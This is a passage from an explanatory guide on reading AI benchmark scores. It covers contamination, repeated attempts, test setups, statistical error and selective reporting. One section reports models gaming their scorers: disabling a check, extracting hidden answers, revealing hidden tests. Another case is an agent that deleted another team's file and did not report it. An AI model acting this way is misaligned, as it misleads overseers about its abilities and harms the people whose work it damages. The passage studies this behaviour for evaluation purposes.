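| OpenBookQA | 98.60% | 14.20% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.21% | 17.21% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.15% | 32.81% | 50% |

On GPQA, ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark, so ERNIE's lead seems to come entirely from leaked questions. On GSM8K and OpenBookQA, ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions that hadn't leaked as on the full test. Applying this calculation to all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, still the highest of the four.

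That figure is probably too high, because ERNIE may have trained on many of the unmatched items too. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but tests the programs more thoroughly. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched the reference code for only 6.1%, so it kept nearly all its credit under the strict rule. If a matching question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average falls to 60.93.

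ERNIE could score almost anywhere between these figures on new questions of equal difficulty. Its fall to last place is strong evidence that its original score is unreliable, but it does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was also one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, in February 2026. The benchmark is a set of 500 bug-fixing problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

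The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests rejected working solutions for using a different function name from the original fix, and others checked for features missing from the problem description.

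These 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a model that hadn't seen the test could score at most around 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

But a model that has seen the original fix can pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it correctly predicted that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

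OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It did not publish an estimate of how many points this exposure added.

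The faulty tests lowered scores, while contamination raised them. A capable model that had never seen the fixes could therefore score below a model that was worse at programming but had memorised some of them.

### Near-duplicates and "soft contamination"

Removing exact copies would still leave problems that have the same solution but different wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on them soft contamination. They count a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For instance, one MBPP problem is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list, and Olmo's training data contains a different program that does the same job.

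Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data. A program picked out the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and an AI judge then decided which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the Codeforces problems. In a sample labelled by people, the judge missed some duplicates and rarely flagged a false one, so the true Codeforces rate is probably higher.

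Researchers trained Olmo on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. Training on Olmo data that was similar to MuSR but contained no duplicates made almost no difference.

A second experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. From their MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test item. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems. On the other 125 problems, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

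This dose may still be too high to represent most benchmarks. People have posted basic Python functions like those in MBPP many times, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because all 125 problems were duplicated at once, 5% of the training examples resembled a single benchmark. The experiment shows that near-duplicates can raise a score considerably, but readers cannot treat 10 points as a standard correction to published results. On ZebraLogic, near-duplicates barely helped, and one way of rewriting the puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

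### When learning from similar problems is legitimate

On one view, soft contamination is just learning. A student who practises on past papers and then passes the exam has learned something, and the same could be true of a model. Writing a function that flattens a list, for example, is ordinary programming knowledge, so we would expect a model that can program to have seen the problem in some form.

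The MBPP experiment gives this argument some support. Training on near-duplicates of half the benchmark raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%, and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model seems to have improved at short programming tasks in general.

The gain on MuSR did not carry over to a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on one benchmark but not on related ones. They admit the evidence is weak. Olmo scored 28% on the detective puzzles, against about 24% for random guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement.

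They also accept that models may be useful even if their learning is shallow, provided that training covers the tasks people need. Whether soft contamination matters then depends on the claim. A high MBPP score is reasonable evidence that a model can write common Python functions, whether or not it trained on similar ones, but much weaker evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar algorithm. The same goes for scores raised by benchmark-targeted training. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend testing models on a second benchmark from the same field, where the models already score well above chance.

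### How well the defences work

A model can't memorise the official answers to a new contest until those answers reach the web. New contests can still contain old ideas, as the 2025 AIME did, and developers can train models for the format years in advance.

Replacing one public benchmark with another may not help for long either. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Scale AI had built this benchmark with larger tasks, whose reference solutions averaged 107 lines across about four files, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*. Models at first scored much lower on it than on Verified, but the harder tasks could explain the gap without any contamination. The best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the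 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Private test sets give stronger protection against contamination. SWE-Bench Pro has a private section of 276 tasks from the code of 18 start-ups. The software vendor Morph reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51.5% on it and 61.5% on the public section. Contamination may account for some of the difference, but the start-ups' code could also be harder to work with. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on private code that Specific Labs licensed from companies. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

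Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who runs a private benchmark on a company's servers has to send the company the questions, so the protection depends partly on the company not keeping or using them.

It also matters who paid for the benchmark and who has seen it. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished solutions, with funding from OpenAI. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

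Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, access to the problems could still have helped it. Without training on the problems, a developer who can see them can find out which areas of mathematics a model is weak in, create similar training problems, or choose the version of a model that scores best. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did any of this, but its competitors did not have the same opportunity.

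Epoch did not give OpenAI the solutions to around 50 problems, which allows a partial check. If a model scores much higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see than on equally hard held-back problems, access probably raised its score. Each held-back problem is worth about 2 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal a large advantage but would easily miss a small one.

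## Correct for attempts, test setup, selective reporting and chance

Even if a model has never seen a test, its published score depends on how many attempts it gets, which tools and memory it has, which results its developer reports, and chance.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 allows a single attempt, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

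pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. Its developer could truthfully report either 20% or 89%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model averages 20% on a benchmark because it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, ten attempts at each problem leave its score at 20%. If it instead has a 20% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts raise its score to 89%. Most benchmarks are somewhere in between, so a reader can't convert exactly between single-attempt and ten-attempt scores.

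A reader can still work out limits on the single-attempt score (pass@1) from a score that allows several attempts. The software developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs function. If all the tasks are equally hard for the model, its pass@1 is about 70%, because 1 − 0.3^4 is about 0.992. If it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is 99.2%, the same as its four-attempt score. The true pass@1 should be between about 70% and 99.2%.

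Human scores can have the same problem. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. People therefore "solved 100%" of the benchmark, but a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still count as solved. Comparing a model's score with that 100% makes the model look worse than comparing it with a typical person's score would.

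### When the best of many attempts is a usable ability

If users have a reliable way to check answers, a pass@10 of 89% means they can get a correct one 89% of the time by letting the model try ten times. The extra attempts cost money, but a programmer with good tests can run ten programs and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with formal proofs and a proof assistant.

Without a checker, a user who picks at random from ten answers, of which two are right on average, succeeds 20% of the time. Pass@10 is also the wrong measure for work that has to succeed every time. An agent that has a 90% chance of completing each step completes ten steps in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

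Majority voting is one of two common ways for developers to choose an answer without a perfect checker. The model answers many times and submits its most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time will be right about 75% of the time with 11 votes. But a model that is right 40% of the time will drop to about 25%, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model favours. On the tiling problem from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a model that usually gave the obvious but wrong answer of 4,048, and only occasionally the correct 2,112, would have submitted 4,048.

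The other method is to have a model judge the candidate answers. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the judge accepts wrong answers. The table continues the example of ten attempts, each with a 20% chance of being correct. The acceptance rates are invented, and the system picks at random from the answers the judge accepts.

| How the system chooses its answer | Chance of submitting a right answer |
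|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 52% |
| Judge accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones | 81% |
| Perfect checker | 89% |

If a system makes several attempts, chooses one itself and submits only that one, the result is a fair single score for the whole system, including the judge that chose the answer. The score is misleading if the developer uses the answer key to choose the best attempt, because users won't have the key.

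### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a score of 70% does not mean the model finished 70% of the games.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the same model scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup. Other models have similar gaps:

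| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not given |

The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns and summarises long conversations so that the model can continue from the summary.

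The 70.3% from the standard setup is the better figure for comparing models, because every model works under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in that setup. The 100% better reflects what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when used as OpenAI intended, but it can't show much progress over GPT-6 Astra, which had already scored 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup.

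Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. The adapter run cost $23,457, compared with $26,098 for the standard run.

Mixing the two setups produces false comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including the site's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard setup. The fair comparison uses Astra's score on the standard setup, 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's.

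Some setups add much more than better memory. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no such help. A setup can also contain knowledge of particular games. A company blog post by Noqta reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a setup built for specific public games. According to the same post, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, would prohibit setups built to solve it but allow general-purpose settings that any customer can use. The adapter for OpenAI's models would be allowed under that rule.

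### When a weak setup hides an ability

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score shows how an independent test can understate a model's ability. In July, OpenAI's researchers examined the model's games and found that ARC Prize's setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so it had to work out the game again on every turn (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). They also found that the setup deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its record of what it had already tried.

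OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model was very bad at learning new games, even though it came fairly close to the average tester under the second setup.

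OpenAI ran the test itself and sells the service whose settings it was recommending. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard approach leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Fairness is a good reason to keep the standard setup, but it doesn't make the low score a good estimate of what the model can do. ARC Prize later also found a large gap between the two setups in its own runs of GPT-6 Astra, and it now reports results from both.

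Too small a budget can have the same effect. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. This matters most when a tester wants to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. One success proves that the model can do the task under some conditions, but a failure may only mean that the tester chose poor conditions. To rule out an ability, a tester should try several setups and raise the budget until the score stops improving.

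### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample.

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the model is right with probability p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p). The variance of the average of n independent answers is p(1 − p) ÷ n, and the standard error is its square root:

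standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 90% score on a 30-question contest is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors, which here is 90% plus or minus 11 points. That interval extends above 100%, which is impossible, because the approximation works badly for small tests with high scores. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives roughly 74% to 97%. Two models that score 90% and 83% on such a contest differ by only two questions, which is very weak evidence about which model is better.

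Halving the standard error of a benchmark score requires four times as many questions. At a score of 90%, a standard error of 1 percentage point requires 900 questions.

Running the same test repeatedly reduces the standard error only to a limited extent, because the questions stay the same. Suppose a model always solves 24 of 30 questions and solves each of the other six half the time. Its average is 90%, with a standard error of 5.5 points for one run. Averaging 16 runs removes most of the luck in the six uncertain questions, but the standard error only falls to 3.8 points. For the same reason, Claude Fable 5.1's 38.8% on the ten private tasks of Real-SWE could have a standard error of up to 15 points, however many times the model attempted each task.

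### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, comparing their results question by question can be much more precise than comparing their overall scores. Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 questions, and A scores 80% while B scores 75%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 290 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 70 |

If we treat the scores as though they came from separate tests, the standard error of the difference is:

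√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.9 points

The lead of 5 points is only 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. But the models got the same result on 360 questions, and those can't tell us which is better. On the other 40, A won 30 and B won 10. The standard error for this paired comparison is:

√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 1.6 points

The lead is now 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that A is better at this kind of question. If the models had disagreed on 160 questions, with A winning 90 and B winning 70, the scores would have been the same but the lead would have been only 1.6 standard errors. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two overall percentages, so they need the results for each question. ARC Prize publishes individual task scores for its public tests, along with the models' outputs and costs.

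### The best of many results looks too good

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and luck moves each score independently, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant will on average look about 3 points better than it is, by chance alone.

| Equal variants tested | Expected overstatement of the best score |
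|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

If the variants truly differ, picking the one with the best score is sensible, and only part of its lead is luck. When the true differences and the noise have the same spread, about half of the winner's lead over the average should disappear on a new test. The developer can remove the bias by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

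The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes are converted into Elo-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large developers could test many private variants and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points, so some of the difference between private variants would have been luck.

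Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit variants, and that testing more of them than a competitor did was not unfair. They also rejected publishing scores for unreleased models, since nobody outside could use those models. Access to the site may have been fair, but the best of 27 results is still biased upwards compared with a competitor's only result.

In Meta's case, the Llama 4 variant with the high rating was also not the version that the public could download. Arena added the public version and tightened its rules on what developers must disclose. According to The Next Web, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, added more private test sets to its index in September 2026 to prevent gaming.

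Developers can select which settings to report, as well as which variants. The six adapter runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the highest score, though the run at maximum effort scored 98.6%. The choice hardly matters here because every run was close to the ceiling, but it would matter if the scores had ranged from 60% to 70%.

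### Which benchmarks a developer publishes

A developer also chooses which tests to mention. Suppose two models are equally good, each runs on 20 benchmarks, and chance shifts the difference between their scores by about 3 points on each. If one model's developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average.

It is hard to find out how often this happens. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 416 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. It kept 158 after dropping those with scores for fewer than three models and applying other filters. Even well-known tests appeared in only some of the reports. The 2025 AIME had scores for 61 models, the difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam for 56, and GSM8K for 10.

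Many of these gaps have innocent explanations. By 2025, for instance, GSM8K was too easy to be worth running. The counts show how much freedom developers have in choosing which scores to report, but not how many poor scores they saw and left out.

A missing result is most informative when the developer has a strong reason to publish it. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GPT-6 Astra result for GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, even though the company defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work. Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of economically important tasks but better on long knowledge-work projects. This fits the suspicion that OpenAI left out a disappointing score, but the company may not have run the test.

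Selective reporting doesn't always hide a weak model, as outside results for GPT-6.2 Astra show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI charted at launch and considers them somewhat selected to flatter the model's price and performance. Some independent results were less impressive. TecStudio reports that the model scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's general index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, did not improve on its predecessor's coding score, and came seventh on an index from the testing company Vals AI. But Mowshowitz also reports independent tests on which it set records, including 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. The model was unusually strong at some things and ordinary at others, which readers could not have learned from OpenAI's charts alone.

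Published numbers can also change. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five figures after publication. The score for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Most of the changes favoured OpenAI, but two raised Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the setup and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise one.

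### Which moments go into the test

Results can also depend strongly on which questions are selected. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, described earlier, the AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time at the 129 moments when the researcher had gone astray. At the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

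Anthropic picked the moments behind the 64% because the researcher's choice was poor, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. A headline could misreport that figure as "Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers". The 20% is unfair to Claude, since it comes from moments when the researcher's choice had already turned out to be strong.

A fair comparison would use a random sample of decisions. If researchers went astray at 20% of them and chose well at the rest, and the two rates held, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion at about 29% of all decisions:

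(0.2 × 64%) + (0.8 × 20%) ≈ 29%

Claude would win half the time only if researchers went wrong in about 68% of their decisions. Neither sample covers the many moments in real sessions that fall between a clear mistake and a clearly good choice.

Anthropic says the 129 moments don't allow a like-for-like comparison between Claude and its researchers. It uses them to compare models over time, which is reasonable because every model is tested on the same moments. Its best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of a little over 4 points. Even if we treat the two results as independent, the 13-point rise is about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

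### What a report should state, and who reruns the tests

A reader can interpret a benchmark score if the report gives:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, and whether customers can use both
- the tools, memory, instructions and budget in the test setup
- the number of attempts per question, and how the system or the developer chose between them
- the number of questions, how somebody selected them, and the standard error
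- the result for each question, so that others can make paired comparisons
- how many variants and settings the developer tried, and which other benchmarks it ran

Outsiders can supply everything except the last item by running the test themselves. ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it has run the model on its hidden test set. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test many models under their own conditions and publish rankings. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied. MathArena tests models on new mathematics contests.

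These reruns are expensive, so testers can rarely do enough of them to measure how much scores vary by chance. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on its hidden games cost about $359,000, and ARC Prize published one score for each combination of setup and reasoning effort.

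## Test whether a high score means useful work

A score can be free of contamination and easy to reproduce without showing that the model would be useful in a job. Whether it does depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use "construct" to mean something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or programming skill.

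A test of programming skill has high construct validity if its tasks resemble the work people need done, its scorer accepts the same results those people would, and models with higher scores also do that work better. A benchmark can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

### A fix that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects but scores solutions with automatic tests. Epoch AI explains that a model's change has to pass two sets of tests, one that the buggy code fails and one that it already passes. Maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, want more from a change than passing these tests.

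Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. One model makes the program treat that date as 28 February. Tests that only check for a crash will pass, but appointments for 29 February will appear a day early. Another model handles the date correctly by copying 40 lines from elsewhere in the project, so anyone who later changes one copy has to remember to change the other. A maintainer would probably reject both changes, but a benchmark that relies on those tests would count both as correct.

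METR (2026) measured how often this happens. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes as they would in real life, without knowing which came from AI. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems, and 47 of the original human-written fixes. Of the AI-written changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, although the projects had merged all of them.

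The low acceptance rate for human work shows how much reviewers disagree about what is good enough. Without it, a reader would blame the models for every rejection. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by the human rate, 0.68.

| | Share of the 95 problems, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Change passed the automatic tests | About 56% |
| Maintainers would merge the change | About 21% |
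| The same, divided by 0.68 | About 31% |

METR puts the gap between the tests and the adjusted acceptance rate at 24 percentage points. Maintainers would have merged about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. Roughly half of the passing AI changes would therefore have been rejected for reasons other than inconsistent reviewing. With only 47 human-written fixes, the 68% could be off by 13 points either way, so that share could be anywhere from about a third to just over half.

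Some of the rejected changes did not fix the bug, and some broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 produced barely more acceptable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

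METR does not conclude that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' changes succeeded when they responded to reviewers and moved towards what the reviewers wanted. Better instructions might also remove many of the quality problems. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in METR's study, is more than a year old.

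### How far a rejected change is from useful

METR had made a smaller comparison seven months earlier. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

That result is less dramatic than it seems, because only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. If the true acceptance rate for passing changes was 37%, as in the later study, all four would be rejected about 16% of the time (0.63⁴). The standard was also stricter in 2025. All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own, which METR counted as a failure that year but told maintainers to ignore in 2026. Three had formatting problems, and three had poor documentation.

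METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that passed the tests so that it was acceptable. The original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so an agent that produced no mergeable work might still have saved up to two thirds of the time, before counting the time spent instructing it and finding the faults. These estimates are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code, but they show that the share of changes a maintainer would merge untouched can understate an agent's usefulness, just as the share that pass the tests can overstate it.

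Newer benchmarks are designed to score what maintainers want. For FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours per task turning their judgement into scoring criteria. Hyrax (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part of the benchmark. Several stronger models have come out since.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so they may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR had maintainers look at changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found this problem on only one, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, found it much more often among the hardest problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, says the underlying difficulty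 is stating what the software should do in measurable terms without dictating how an agent should do it.

### Passing by exploiting the scorer

A model can also get a high score without attempting the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, though "cheating" here is not a claim about the model's intent. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguished two forms in late 2025. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example by downloading a later version of the software that already contains the fix. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen even with a problem the model has never seen. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without solving the problem.

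OpenAI's o4-mini passed one SWE-bench task, about a bug that made an internal check fail, by disabling the check. On a security benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server offline by using a particular known flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead. CAISI confirmed that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks through such tricks, which would add only one percentage point to its score. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, every model tried at least once to guess the secret text that proves a solution, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded.

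Cheating can distort a result far more when it is concentrated in the most informative tasks. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some tasks the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, or submitted code that revealed the hidden tests.

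| How METR treats an attempt that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

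Cheating rates differ greatly between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little because the estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

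To see what such rates could do to a benchmark score, suppose that two models each score 70% and the scorer accepts every cheated attempt:

score without cheating = reported score − share of attempts that passed by cheating

The model scored 70%. If it cheated on 0.8% of the tasks, it solved at least 69.2% honestly, but if it cheated on 62.8%, it may have solved only 7.2% honestly. Even then, its real ability could be anywhere between 7.2% and 70%, because it might have been able to solve some or all of the tasks it cheated on.

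However, subtracting Gray Swan's rates from another benchmark's scores would be a mistake, because cheating depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model, as METR notes. Gray Swan also counts conduct that no scorer would reward. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. Testers have to look for cheating in the runs that produced the score. They will still miss some, which is why UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates its own monitor finds as lower bounds.

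### What most benchmarks leave out

Even a scoring method that nobody can game measures only the tasks in the test. Test makers prefer tasks that are short, complete and easy to mark, and a lot of paid work is none of these.

| Part of real work | What a benchmark usually does | A test that includes more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Gives the full task and all necessary files | A version of OpenAI's GDPval with less context, on which models did worse |
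| Large existing codebases | Uses a small program, or a small change to a large one. The human fixes in METR's SWE-bench sample averaged about 17 lines | METR's 2025 tasks, most of them in a project of 8 million lines |
| Coordination | Allows one submission, with no colleagues to ask | Studies of real pull requests, where agents answer reviewers |
| Long duration | Sets tasks that take a person minutes or hours | The Remote Labor Index, whose projects took people 29 hours on average |
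| Costly mistakes | Gives zero for any failure, harmless or not | Gray Swan's scenarios, which record damage such as the deleted file |

Accounting for the last row can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and does no harm when it fails, while another completes 95% but deletes something valuable in one task out of 100. A benchmark ranks the second agent higher. If one deletion cancels the value of ten completed tasks, the first agent's work is worth 90 tasks per 100 and the second's is worth 85 (95 − 10).

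Chan and colleagues observe that benchmarks for AI research mostly cover software engineering and seldom cover coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

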